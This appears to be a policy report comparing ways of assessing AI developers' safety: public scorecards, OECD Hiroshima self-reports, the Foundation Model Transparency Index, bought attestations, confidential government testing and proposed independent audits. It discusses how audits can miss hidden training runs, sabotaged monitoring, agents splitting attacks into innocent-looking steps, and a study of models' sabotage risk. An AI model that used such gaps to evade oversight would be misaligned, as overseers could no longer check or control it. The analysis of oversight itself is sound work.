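Grades were lowest in existential safety, which covers how companies plan to control systems that match or exceed human abilities. Even the leading companies got no better than a D+. In risk assessment, the panel found that no company had run a human uplift trial on its flagship model. These trials measure how much a model increases people's ability to cause harm, for example by comparing how far volunteers get with and without it.

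Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, and xAI, now called SpaceXAI according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, fell from fourth to seventh. In the previous edition, xAI, Z.ai, Meta and DeepSeek came fourth to seventh, all with a D (Fortune, 2025), so Meta's rise of two places is modest. Still, Meta was the only company whose grade improved, from D to D+. Reviewers credited it with more testing, more detailed threat modeling and rewards for reporting flaws that could lead to catastrophe.

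xAI dropped from a D to an F. Reviewers found "gaping holes" in its risk assessment and criticized it over reports that people had used its Grok chatbot to make sexual images, including images of minors. Two other things changed at the same time. xAI failed to answer the survey for the first time since the first edition, and the institute added two indicators, on safety incidents and military use, to the current harms domain, where xAI got an F. The published grades don't show how much of the fall came from each.

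Mistral, which was new to the index, came last, with a score of 0.33 on a scale where a C is worth 2. It had no published safety policy and did poorly on safety benchmarks. The panel also found that its leaders consistently downplay the risks of advanced AI. The Future of Life Institute contrasts Mistral's record with Europe's lead in regulating AI safety.

The experts' individual grades are confidential, so readers can't tell whether a C reflects agreement or an average of a B and a D. Letter grades also exaggerate small differences. The institute lists OpenAI's overall score of 2.28 as a C in its table and a C+ in its text.

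### The same company on three scorecards

Only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta appear on all three scorecards.

| Company | Wang and colleagues | Stelling and colleagues | Future of Life Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+ |
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C |
| Google | 77% | 20% | C |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | D+ |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | Not graded |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% | Not graded |
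| Nvidia | 50% | 16% | Not graded |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% | Not graded |
| xAI | Not scored | 16% | F |

Of these four companies, Anthropic and OpenAI take the top two places on each scorecard, and Google and Meta come below them. The order of the top two means little because OpenAI leads on the White House commitments by one indicator out of 30, and Anthropic leads on safety policies by one percentage point. Weighting can also change the size of a gap. OpenAI's lead on the White House commitments grows from 3 points to 8 if each commitment counts equally.

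Meta scores higher than Google only on safety policies, again by one point. Stelling and colleagues gave credit for explicit commitments, and they say Meta's policy is more specific about how harm could occur and how the company will monitor released models. Google DeepMind's policy more often leaves the decision to the company. Broader assessments also count research and reports on individual models, among other things, and Google does better on these.

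The scorecards differ far more in the scores they give than in how they rank companies. OpenAI's scores of 83% and 33% are both plausible because the standards are so different. It needed public evidence of steps that met what the researchers considered a minimum standard to earn the higher score. Full marks on the safety policy criteria would have required exemplary plans modeled on those of high-risk industries. Neither percentage measures how safe OpenAI's models are.

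For its safety frameworks domain, the Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and drew on its evidence, but its own panel assigned the grades. Agreement between the two scorecards is therefore weaker confirmation than it would be if they were independent. The results also depend heavily on the grader. SaferAI gave Anthropic's policy 34%, while the panel gave it a B-. The panel had a newer version of the policy, but that probably doesn't explain the gap, since reviewers criticized the new version for weakening a promise to pause development.

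The security of model weights is the clearest example of how method affects results. Amazon met only one of the three White House indicators that Wang and colleagues used on the subject, fewer than Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. But when Stelling and colleagues applied SaferAI's criteria for security measures, Amazon came first with 74%, against 49% for Microsoft and 40% each for Anthropic and OpenAI. Wang and colleagues looked for evidence of particular practices, including an insider threat program, in documents from before 2025, while Stelling and colleagues gave credit for detail in a single policy. The institute did not grade companies' investment in protecting weights, because they rarely disclose it.

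### Do the scorecards reward disclosure instead of safety?

A company that protects its models well but says little about it will do badly on all three scorecards, while one that publishes strong commitments and ignores them could do well. This is a serious objection to using scorecards as a guide to safety, and their creators accept parts of it.

Wang and colleagues gave a zero both when a company's documents fell short and when they found no document. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and companies have good reason to keep some security measures secret. The researchers reply that the public should be able to check these commitments because they were prominent public promises by companies that claim to favor transparency. They add that every indicator of model-weight security was met by at least one company, which suggests that the others could disclose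 more without endangering themselves.

That is a good argument for more disclosure, but it does not show that the 11 companies with zeros left their weights unprotected. The 17% average is better read as a measure of how little outsiders could confirm at the end of 2024.

Stelling and colleagues have a stronger reply because they claim less. They set out to judge documents, and they chose practices that they think belong in a public policy. A low score then means that the policy, taken at face value, probably describes inadequate risk management, whatever the company does in private. This reply defends low scores better than high ones, because a company may not follow its policy. Stelling and colleagues point to xAI, which committed to sharing evaluation results but released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them.

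Ambitious promises may also be easier for some companies to make than for others. On 24 of the 65 criteria, the best score went to a company outside the five that Stelling and colleagues regard as leading in model capabilities. G42, for instance, scored 90% for commitments that included annual external audits. The leaders could perhaps learn from these companies, but the authors also suggest that companies outside the lead face less pressure to carry out what they write. They acknowledge that outsiders cannot tell good practice from good documentation without independent auditing.

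The AI Safety Index partly tests the objection that publishing is only public relations, because it grades some results as well as disclosures. Its current harms domain includes safety benchmarks from outside researchers and a record of incidents. Companies with better grades for information sharing also tend to have better grades for current harms, which would be unlikely if the objection were right. Converting the nine companies' letter grades to numbers gives a correlation of about 0.8, where 1 would be a perfect match. There are exceptions, such as Meta, which shares slightly more than Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud but has a worse grade for harms.

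This is encouraging for the scorecards, but nine companies are too few to settle the matter, and some experts may have graded both domains. The leaders could also do well in both for some other reason. Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike That Killed*, reports that the institute's chair, Max Tegmark, declined to speculate on whether the top three do well because they are American or because they are the richest and most experienced.

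Other parts of the index reward disclosure directly. One of the ten information sharing indicators is whether a company answered the institute's own survey. xAI did not answer, so it lost credit on that indicator and a chance to supply evidence for others. Another indicator is whether the company endorsed a call to prohibit developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable. A company could reject that policy position and still test its models carefully.

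Missing information also makes the panel's work harder. On governance, some reviewers found little to evaluate at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers at these companies. Chinese companies may be at a disadvantage because they answer mainly to binding rules and government standards and make fewer voluntary commitments. The institute briefed its reviewers on Chinese regulation to reduce this bias. It concedes that it can hardly tell poor transparency from poor practice and has to assume companies' official reports are truthful.

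Companies have defended themselves by pointing to their own efforts. After the previous edition, an OpenAI representative told The Independent that the company works with independent experts to build safeguards and tests its models rigorously. Google's spokesperson cited its Frontier Safety Framework, the policy that SaferAI scored at 20%. These replies would be more persuasive if the companies included evidence that outsiders could check.

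Sometimes even the company lacks the relevant facts. Anthropic has the index's best grade for current harms, although reviewers criticized its military work and a reported link between its technology and a missile strike on a girls' school in Iran. Krishan recounts that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, conceded to Bloomberg that he didn't know how the system had been used in the strike. A panel working from public documents and a survey was unlikely to find out.

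## Which companies volunteer to be assessed, and on what terms?

Researchers can score a company from public documents without its consent, but they need its cooperation to learn much more. Companies cooperate in three main ways. Some write reports about themselves for an international body or a research team, some pay a firm to vouch for them, and a few let the US government test their models. The terms vary widely, especially in who checks the company's claims and how much the public can read.

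### Reports under the Hiroshima code

The main international program for self-reports comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy democracies. In 2024 the G7 governments wanted a way to monitor how companies apply the Hiroshima code of conduct, so the OECD designed a questionnaire and launched it in February 2025. Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, studied the first round of answers (HAIP stands for Hiroshima AI Process). The questionnaire originally had 39 questions on seven themes, including how a company tests for risks, who handles incidents, how it labels AI-generated content and what safety research it funds. Most questions were open-ended and answers had no set length, and the first 24 reports ran from 9 to 60 pages.

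According to *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OECD staff check only that an organization is based in an eligible country, has answered every question and has supplied working links. They do not assess the substance of the answers, which the organization attests are true to the best of its knowledge. The OECD may ask for non-public supporting information, and it can remove an organization from its list of participants if the answers prove false or the organization's conduct does not match them. But it does not look for errors, so a journalist, a customer or an employee would probably have to find them. The OECD also states that a listing is neither an endorsement nor a certificate.

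According to the OECD's public list, 25 organizations filed reports in 2025 and 35 in 2026 as of November 19. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft filed in both years, and Cohere joined them in 2026. Meta and xAI have not filed. Chinese developers appear to be ineligible, because participants must come from countries that belong to the OECD or an associated AI partnership, or adhere to the OECD's recommendation on AI. The other participants include telephone companies, consultancies, the Paris transport operator RATP and a preparatory school in South Korea.

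The framework requires organizations to report every year, but many don't. Nine of the 25 that reported in 2025, including Amazon, SoftBank and AI21 Labs, had not filed again by November 19, 2026. When the OECD (2026) launched version 2.0 of the framework in May, it named more than 50 organizations that had pledged to complete it. Fewer than half had filed by November 19, and Amazon and Mistral were among those that had not. They can still file, since the OECD accepts reports at any time, and its next analysis will include those filed by January 15, 2027.

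Companies seem more likely to file a report when their own government encourages it. No French organization filed in 2025, but ten did in 2026, when France held the G7 presidency and hosted the launch of version 2.0. Japanese organizations filed nine of the 25 reports in 2025, and Japan had started the Hiroshima process during its own presidency.

Bogen and colleagues found most of the answers general and hard to verify. Many organizations did not distinguish their current practices from their plans, and few gave figures such as error rates. Some of the large developers under the most public scrutiny gave less detail than smaller firms and linked to their own policy documents instead. The study came from the Brookings Institution, which receives donations from Google, Microsoft and Amazon, and one of its authors has since joined Amazon.

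Version 2.0 combines tick boxes with written answers, so readers can count how many companies claim to follow a practice, though the counts don't show whether the claims are true. The OECD's *Governing agentic AI* covers the 31 reports filed between June and September 2026. Of the organizations that filed them, 26 build or use AI agents. Twenty of the 26 describe specific ways of identifying the risks of agents, but only eight say that they assess the whole system, including the tools and data an agent can reach.

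The OECD concluded from the first round that larger technology firms tend to have more advanced practices, particularly for assessing risks to society as a whole. This is plausible, since large firms have more staff, and a company that builds a general-purpose model has more such risks to assess than a consultancy does. However, the evidence consists of the companies' own descriptions, and large firms can also afford to hire people who write good answers. The comparison also includes few small firms, since 18 of the first 24 organizations had at least 250 employees. Small firms may still do careful work. One with fewer than ten employees reported in 2026 that it checks what each AI tool can connect to and what the tool could do without human action.

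### Who cooperates with the Transparency Index

The OECD does not score the reports it receives, but the Foundation Model Transparency Index gives every company a public score. The index is therefore a better test of which developers will cooperate when the result might embarrass them. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators of disclosure. These cover how a company built its main model (such as the data and computing power it used), the model itself, and how people use it.

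The team asked 23 companies to write reports on their own practices. Seven agreed: AI21 Labs, Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, OpenAI and Writer, which sells AI to businesses. In 2024, 14 of 19 companies had agreed, including all seven of these. The other seven, including Anthropic and Mistral, did not take part again.

The researchers used public information to score six other companies without their reports: Anthropic, xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Midjourney and Mistral. The remaining ten received no score. Stability AI and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) did not reply, while Microsoft, Nvidia, Apple, Adobe, Baidu, Cohere and 01.AI declined. One company said it did not see itself as an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy. A third considered this kind of transparency inappropriate for a company that sells to businesses. Yet the three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all focus on business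 customers. IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history.

Cooperation probably raises a company's score. The top three all wrote their own reports, and the bottom three (Mistral, Midjourney and xAI) did not. Every company, including those that had not submitted a report, could also respond to its draft score, and scores rose by almost 10 points on average during this stage. But a company can be open without writing a report. Anthropic did not submit one, yet it disclosed nearly everything OpenAI disclosed, plus some things OpenAI did not.

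The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, but the two aren't directly comparable because 55 of the 100 indicators were new and the team made several of the old ones stricter. Companies did stop disclosing some information, however. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not.

### Certificates and attestations that companies buy

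Companies that sell software to other businesses often want a written assessment from an outside firm. Workday announced two in June 2025. Coalfire, a cybersecurity firm, attested that Workday's practices align with the NIST AI Risk Management Framework, and Schellman, an audit and certification firm, certified the company under ISO/IEC 42001. Workday called both "accreditations", although that term properly applies to assessors.

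Schellman's certificate means that the policies, responsibilities and regular reviews through which Workday runs its AI work met the standard's requirements. NIST's framework has no pass mark, so for its attestation Coalfire had to judge how well Workday's handling of AI risk matched a flexible list of outcomes. Workday says on its blog that the certificate is evidence of the quality of its overall program, that the attestation is evidence of its approach to risk, and that the evaluations covered fairness testing. This gives some assurance that Workday tests its products for bias, but not that a particular hiring tool passed.

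Workday's announcement includes a short statement from each assessor but no scores or list of findings, so the public has little to judge. Mandy Pote of Coalfire said that Workday explained the design of its AI program and backed this up with documents and evidence. She did not say which of the 72 subcategories Coalfire examined, how many AI systems it looked at or whether it found any weaknesses. Danny Manimbo of Schellman said his firm was "proud to have been Workday's trusted partner". Workday chose both firms, and this is how a supplier talks about a client, though it doesn't show that either firm was lenient. Business customers can often read fuller reports if they agree to keep them confidential, but the job applicants whom Workday's software helps to sort generally can't.

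A newer kind of certificate includes tests of the product itself. On October 19, 2026, the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, announced a joint offering with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents. *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (The Professions Cloud, 2026) explains that the offering combines two existing products, SOC 2 and AIUC-1. SOC 2 is a report in which an accounting firm examines a company's controls over matters such as security and privacy, and AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents.

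AIUC-1 testers try to make an agent misbehave in thousands of scenarios, many based on real incidents, according to Fieldguide (2026), a company that makes AI software for auditors and holds the certificate. The tests take place at least every quarter, which is an advantage over an annual review of policies because an agent can start to behave differently after its developer changes the underlying model. But the certificate is narrow. The one KPMG (2026) announced, after more than 900 tests, covered only a platform called aIQ Capture and not the firm's other uses of AI. The number of tests also means little unless readers know how many the agent failed and how many failures the standard allows.

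AIUC has several roles that a stricter system would separate. It accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, and helps companies find and fix gaps before the audit. This preparation usually takes four to eight weeks, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, which helped develop the standard. AIUC also sells insurance for AI agents, which gives it some reason to be strict, since it could lose money if an agent it insures causes damage. But that incentive applies only to losses a policy would cover, and AIUC would attract few customers if few companies could earn the certificate. The company seeking the certificate also chooses its auditor and which agent to submit.

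### Confidential tests by the government

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models under voluntary agreements with five developers. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that the center signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic had made theirs earlier, when the center was called the US AI Safety Institute.

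Under these agreements, developers can give CAISI a model before its public release. They often supply a version with weaker safeguards or none, so that evaluators can test what the model can do when it doesn't refuse. Specialists from elsewhere in government may take part, and some tests can take place in classified settings. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased.

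The testers get more access than people who compile public scorecards, and the developer doesn't hire them. Even so, the tests do not amount to a public assessment of a company. They focus on national security, so a model could do well on them and still give teenagers dangerous advice. They examine a model's abilities, not how the company is run. Testing a model without its safeguards also can't show how well those safeguards work. Most importantly, the public doesn't get a set of results for each company. Signing an agreement shows that a developer was willing to be tested, but not how its models did or whether it fixed any problems. NIST describes the product improvements that follow from testing as voluntary.

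The White House testing framework of August 2026 is even harder to judge because its text is secret. A June 2 executive order required officials to finish it by August 1, and they did. Shortly before a briefing for companies, Semafor reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not yet seen the details. Semafor expected the framework to resemble the testing already under way, and noted that companies left out of the briefing might have to decide whether to join without knowing the terms.

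Twenty-eight organizations, ranging from the progressive Center for American Progress to the conservative Americans for Prosperity, asked the president on September 9 to publish the framework. In their letter, published by ARI (2026), they accepted that the government might need to withhold some parts for security reasons, but argued that sharing the framework with only the largest companies would put smaller and open-source developers at a disadvantage. The administration has since declined to produce key documents, despite a September agreement with a nonprofit that sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The government could publish its criteria and still keep the results confidential, so that outsiders would at least know what a participating company had agreed to.

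### Who takes part in what

Developers pick and choose among these programs. The table shows Hiroshima reports up to November 19, 2026, and CAISI agreements announced by May 2026.

| Company | Hiroshima reports | Wrote a report for the 2025 Transparency Index | CAISI agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2025 and 2026 | Yes | Yes |
| Google | 2025 and 2026 | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | 2025 and 2026 | No | Yes |
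| Microsoft | 2025 and 2026 | No | Yes |
| Amazon | 2025 | Yes | No |
| Cohere | 2026 | No | No |
| Meta | None | Yes | No |
| xAI | None | No | Yes |
| Mistral | None, but pledged one | No | No |

Only OpenAI and Google took part in all three programs. Microsoft and Cohere wrote reports for the OECD, which gives no scores, but declined to write them for the Index, which does. xAI joined only the program with confidential results. This looks like a preference for programs that cannot produce a bad public grade, but Meta is a clear exception, since it wrote a report for the Index and has never filed one with the OECD.

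### Why companies join

Companies probably buy attestations mainly to satisfy customers. Workday said it sought its two documents to give customers confidence in how it develops AI. Assessors sell their services on the same basis. In *AI Accuracy*, the accounting firm Sensiba offers clients shorter sales cycles, evidence for corporate purchasing departments and lower legal liability. This sales pitch shows what an assessor thinks companies want, but it does not prove that clients get these benefits.

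Customers matter for self-reports as well. *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, a post for the OECD, describes interviews with 11 of the first 19 organizations to file Hiroshima reports. Some companies that sell to other businesses used the reports to inform clients and clarify who was responsible for which risks. Government purchasing seems to be a weaker incentive so far. Bogen and colleagues recommend that governments count a good report in a company's favor when they award contracts, which suggests that this is not yet common.

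Companies also care about their reputation, but perhaps only up to a point. The five members of the Frontier Model Forum in the Transparency Index (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little reason to aim for a high one. If so, public scores could lead the worst performers to improve without getting the leaders to do much more.

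The interviewers found that some companies also used their reports to gain policymakers' trust, influence future rules or show that they were ready for them. In a post for the OECD, *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage*, Paula Goldman of Salesforce argues that conflicting national rules hold back responsible adoption of AI and that companies need a common framework. Salesforce helped to develop version 2.0. These accounts show that many companies see voluntary reporting as a way to help make the rules, but not that they volunteer to prevent binding laws, a motive they would be unlikely to admit to an interviewer.

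Many of the companies interviewed said preparing the report was as useful as publishing it, because several departments had to agree on terms and on who was responsible for what.

### Why companies stay out

Participation takes time. The Transparency Index gave companies four weeks to address 100 indicators, with up to two more weeks on request. That is a serious burden for a small firm, but a poor excuse for Apple, Microsoft or Nvidia. Lack of awareness can't explain every absence either. Fewer than half of the 17 organizations on the task force that helped develop the Hiroshima questionnaire had filed a report when Bogen and colleagues did their study.

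Secrecy and legal risk are more convincing reasons for large developers to withhold information, especially about training data. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each earned at most 3 of the 34 points for disclosing the data, computing power and other resources behind their models. A list of data sources could help competitors and copyright holders who want to sue. Anthropic settled one copyright case for $1.5 billion in 2025. Wan and colleagues do not prove that lawsuits caused companies to withhold this information, but a company's lawyers would have good reason to recommend it. Even a general self-report carries some risk, because the OECD makes each organization solely responsible for the accuracy of what it publishes.

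Companies also fear a poor result. At a meeting in Tokyo in June 2025, researchers presented a draft system for scoring the Hiroshima reports, and several participants strongly objected. According to the OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting*, they argued that a ranking could penalize honesty and deter participation. They have a point, because a company that admits to a gap in its testing might score lower than one that writes vaguely about its commitment to safety. But a company with weak practices has just as much reason to oppose a ranking. Bogen and colleagues suspect that some companies resist closer comparison because it would expose their shortcomings.

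An assessor can make refusal less attractive by scoring companies that don't cooperate. Microsoft and Nvidia declined to take part in the Transparency Index and do not appear in its ranking, so they avoided the risk of a low score. xAI did not submit a report, but the researchers gave it 14 out of 100 based on public documents. Scoring a company this way takes a lot of work, and the team did it for only six of the 16 companies that sent no report.

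## What can an independent audit establish that a scorecard or self-report cannot?

An outside scorer can see what a company promises but usually can't tell whether it keeps those promises. An independent auditor can ask for the evidence, which is in test logs, emails and the memories of employees. If a developer reports that its chatbot passed a safety test, an auditor could rerun the test, read what managers wrote about the result, and ask the engineers whether anyone had pressed them to finish early.

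In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues wrote that frontier AI auditing, as they define it, did not yet exist, though they counted a few recent reviews as examples of its lowest level. The case for such audits is therefore based partly on a proposed design and partly on experience in other industries, including a large experiment with pollution auditors in India.

### What the auditor would examine

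Under one definition, an auditor checks a company against its own claims and against relevant standards, which can come from the law, industry practice or the company's own policies. Checking only the claims would reward companies for claiming little. For example, a developer could claim only that it had thought about safety before a release, which would be easy to prove but would not make anyone safer.

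The proposed audits cover four kinds of risk:

- people who misuse AI on purpose, for example in cyberattacks
- systems that behave in ways nobody intended, such as an agent that deletes critical files
- theft of models or data, or tampering with them
- harm that grows out of people's dealings with AI, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot

Brundage and colleagues compared this list with 300 recent entries in a public database of AI incidents. The list covered all the incidents that involved frontier AI and did very significant harm. They deliberately left out slower changes to society, such as people losing skills as they hand over more of their thinking to AI.

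The proposed audit would cover the whole company, including its models and the software around them, its governance (who decides on releases, and whether staff feel able to object) and its computing hardware. Hardware matters because if a company cannot explain what its chips were doing last month, it may have trained a model that the auditor doesn't know about.

### How a correct finding can mislead

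Suppose an auditor tests a developer's main chatbot and correctly concludes that it will not help with cyberattacks. Brundage and colleagues describe four ways people could draw the wrong conclusion about the company from this finding. They call these "abstraction errors" because each treats one part of the company as if it stood for the whole.

- *Portfolio blindness*: The auditor examined the most visible system and missed a riskier one. Developers also run research models, previews for partners, versions for particular customers, and internal tools with broader permissions than the public product.
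- *Configuration drift*: The model stays the same, but the company changes the system around it. An engineer might relax a filter or let the chatbot use a new tool the week after the audit.
- *Non-compositional safety*: Parts that are safe separately can be unsafe together. The chatbot may refuse to plan an attack, while an agent built on the same model carries one out as a series of innocent-looking steps. The reverse also happens, when strong controls keep a worrying model at low risk.
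- *Boundary mismatch*: The company guards its public service well but leaves the servers that store its model weights exposed. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without any of the safeguards that the auditor tested.

This is a convincing argument against judging a company by tests of one model, but it does not show that an auditor can cover a whole company well. On a fixed budget, an auditor who covers more must examine each part less closely, so readers need to know how thoroughly each part was examined.

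### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for this purpose. The levels differ partly in how much access the auditor has. With "black-box" access, an auditor can only send a system inputs and read its outputs. "Gray-box" access adds a partial view of the system's workings, such as the model's written reasoning, and "white-box" access covers everything, including the weights. The last column gives their January 2026 judgment of each level's readiness. In dating the top two levels, they assumed that significant investment would begin soon.

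| Level and duration | Access | Methods | Can detect | Can miss | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited: weeks to a few months | Mainly black-box access to several versions of one system, plus some internal documents | Private tests, brief attempts to break safeguards, a few interviews | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, glaring gaps between policies and documents | Undisclosed models, any intentional concealment | Possible already |
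| AAL-2, moderate: months | Gray-box access to key systems, records of decisions, incidents and computing use | Repeating some of the company's own tests, checking that the tested model is the one in use, interviews across departments | Carelessness, cherry-picked results, gaps between policy and practice | Problems outside the sample, sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high: several years | White-box access to all models, authority to examine any system or decision | Continuous monitoring, accounting for computing power, reviewing major decisions as they happen | Most concealment, undisclosed major training runs | Sabotaged monitoring equipment, collusion among several parties | Possibly early 2027 |
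| AAL-4, very high: continuous | The same, plus facilities and hardware at short notice | Several independent teams, tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, rewards for whistleblowers | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new methods of evasion | Possibly late 2027 |

The main difference is between the second and third levels, because only the third level and above aim to catch deception. An AAL-1 auditor takes the company's statements largely at face value. An AAL-2 auditor relies mostly on direct evidence but still assumes that the sampled areas are typical and that the company is not actively deceiving anyone. Both can catch mistakes, and AAL-2 can also catch sloppiness, but a company that lied skillfully could pass either.

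An auditor at those levels could look for a hidden training run by accounting for computing power. A developer with 10,000 AI chips has 10,000 × 24 × 30 = 7.2 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. If reliable records account for 7 million of them, a secret training run on those chips could have used at most 200,000 that month, or about 3% of the total. The auditor can then ask whether that would be enough to train a dangerous model. This works only if the auditor knows about all the chips and can trust the logs, which is why AAL-4 includes checks of the hardware. Some serious acts would hardly show up in such accounts. Brundage and colleagues give the examples of switching off a safety feature and carrying model weights out of a data center on a USB stick.

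They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They acknowledge that some other professions would not call AAL-1 an audit. They count METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might commit sabotage among the first examples of AAL-1. METR has since begun working inside companies. Even at this lowest level, METR has read the unredacted version of a company's safety document and told the public whether the redactions were reasonable, which no outside scorer could have done.

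### One claim, four kinds of assessment

Suppose a developer claims that its model weights are protected against theft. The claim matters because thieves could remove the model's safeguards and pass it on. It is also vague, because the developer hasn't specified which attackers it can keep out. Keeping out a criminal gang is much easier than keeping out a foreign intelligence service, and *AI Security Priorities* (2026) ranks protecting weights against the most capable attackers among the hardest problems in AI security.

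A self-report can explain what a company means by its claims. When Anthropic introduced its "ASL-3" protections in May 2025, it said the security controls aimed to prevent the theft of model weights. Its accompanying report describes the attackers it had in mind, their likely methods, and Anthropic's controls, monitoring and audits. *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* (Crouse, 2025) reports that one control limits how much data can leave the company's network. Model weights are very large files, so the limit slows a thief down and gives the company more time to notice. Anthropic's policy at the time covered attackers such as organized criminals and corporate spies, but not insiders who were sophisticated or working for a state.

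This is much more informative than a bare claim of protection, but readers cannot check whether the limit applies to every server or whether staff have found ways around it. Some details also stay secret. A separate risk report by Anthropic covers model weight security in about two pages, and the company redacted the entire appendix just before it, including its title.

An outside scorecard can show whether a company's claim is precise enough to check. SaferAI's *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* examined a policy that promised to make stealing the company's model weights "extremely difficult" for non-state attackers, and eventually for states. The policy scored 0% on a criterion for measurable security thresholds because it gave none. That is a fair criticism of the promise, but the scorers did not learn how secure the company's servers were.

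A commissioned attestation gives an outsider access to internal evidence. An accounting firm preparing a SOC 2 report on security might check who has access to a system and whether former employees have lost theirs. According to Brundage and colleagues, conventional security audits of this kind are mature, and some leading developers use them, but methods for assessing the protection of model weights are far less developed. The company also helps decide which systems the report covers. If the report covers only the service that customers use, the firm can truthfully report that every control worked even if the weights are stored on a research server that nobody examined.

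An independent auditor would probably begin by asking where all the copies of a model's weights are, including any earlier versions, backups, and copies the company has sent to a customer's data center. The auditor could then check who can reach each copy, compare the access logs with the written policy, and hire specialists to attempt a theft under controlled conditions. If the company refused without good reason to show the logs, the auditor could count the refusal against it, as financial auditors do.

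An AAL-2 audit might conclude that the specialists, using the skills of a criminal gang, failed to copy the weights in six weeks, but that two research servers lacked the promised controls. That finding would be far more useful than any of the other results. It would still not prove that the weights are safe from a foreign government because, as Brundage and colleagues point out, a real state attacker might succeed where a simulated one failed. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, AI developers lack the classified intelligence about threats that governments have, and most private auditors would lack it too.

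A lack of known thefts wouldn't settle the question either. The safety report found no publicly confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025, but a company might not notice or disclose a theft. Thieves have taken other AI research secrets from at least two frontier companies, according to Brundage and colleagues.

The table compares the four kinds of assessment. Its last column describes audits as Brundage and colleagues propose them, with more access than most outside assessors get today.

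| | Self-report | Outside scorecard | Commissioned attestation | Independent audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Access** | The company sees everything, readers see what it publishes | Public documents, sometimes answers to a survey | Internal evidence about the agreed systems | Non-public evidence from across the company, deeper at higher levels |
| **Choice of scope** | The company | The scorers | Largely the company, within a named framework | Agreed in a contract, but the auditor can widen it |
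| **Payment** | The company | Usually a nonprofit or university | The company | Possibly the company at AAL-1 and AAL-2, someone else from AAL-3 |
| **Power to publish** | The company | The scorers, without permission | Usually the company decides who sees the full report | The public gets at least the scope, level and conclusions, with secrets removed |
| **Shelf life** | Until practices change, which readers may not hear about | Until practices change or the next edition appears | A fixed period, often a year or more | Days or weeks for fast-changing systems, longer for governance |

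### Who pays the auditor?

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) places auditors on a scale by who controls them, from a company that reviews itself to an auditor who is appointed and paid by someone else and has an enforceable right of access. Most outside audits of algorithms fall in between, because the audited company pays for them.

Self-certification, at the bottom of the scale, is clearly dangerous. The US aviation regulator let Boeing's own employees certify 96% of the parts of its 737 MAX. Brundage and colleagues report that in internal surveys, 39% of the employees doing such work perceived "undue pressure" from management. Two crashes of the aircraft killed 346 people.

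Hiring an outside firm reduces this pressure but does not remove it, because the firm may want another contract. Paying the auditor the same fee whatever it finds is therefore a sensible rule, but not enough by itself.

Other professions treat a client as a threat to an audit firm's independence when it provides more than about 10% or 15% of the firm's fees. That threshold would be hard to apply to AI audits, because a firm that audited only frontier developers would need at least seven clients paying equal fees to keep each below 15%, and there are not many more frontier developers than that. Audit firms could take on other work, but consulting for the same developers would make the conflict of interest worse.

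AI assessors also depend on companies for access. A charity that accepts no money from a developer still needs permission to test the developer's next model, so it has a reason to avoid giving offense. Changing who pays will not solve this problem unless the auditor also has a secure right to keep testing the developer's models.

Brundage and colleagues list several other possible sources of money, including insurers, a fund run by a regulator, business customers and a levy on the industry. They don't choose among these because there is little evidence on how well each works, but they want progress toward an alternative by the end of 2026. They find insurers promising, but two of the paper's authors work for AIUC, which insures AI agents, and so have an interest in that option. The proposal requires outside payment only from AAL-3 upward, so a company could reach the near-term goal of AAL-2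 with an auditor it had chosen and paid.

### What happened when polluters stopped paying their auditors

The best experimental evidence on this problem comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, highly polluting plants there have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hires and pays a private firm, which visits three times a year, measures air and water pollution, and sends its report to the plant and the state regulator.

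The system had safeguards. Auditors needed a certificate, which they could lose for a false report, and could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while auditing a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

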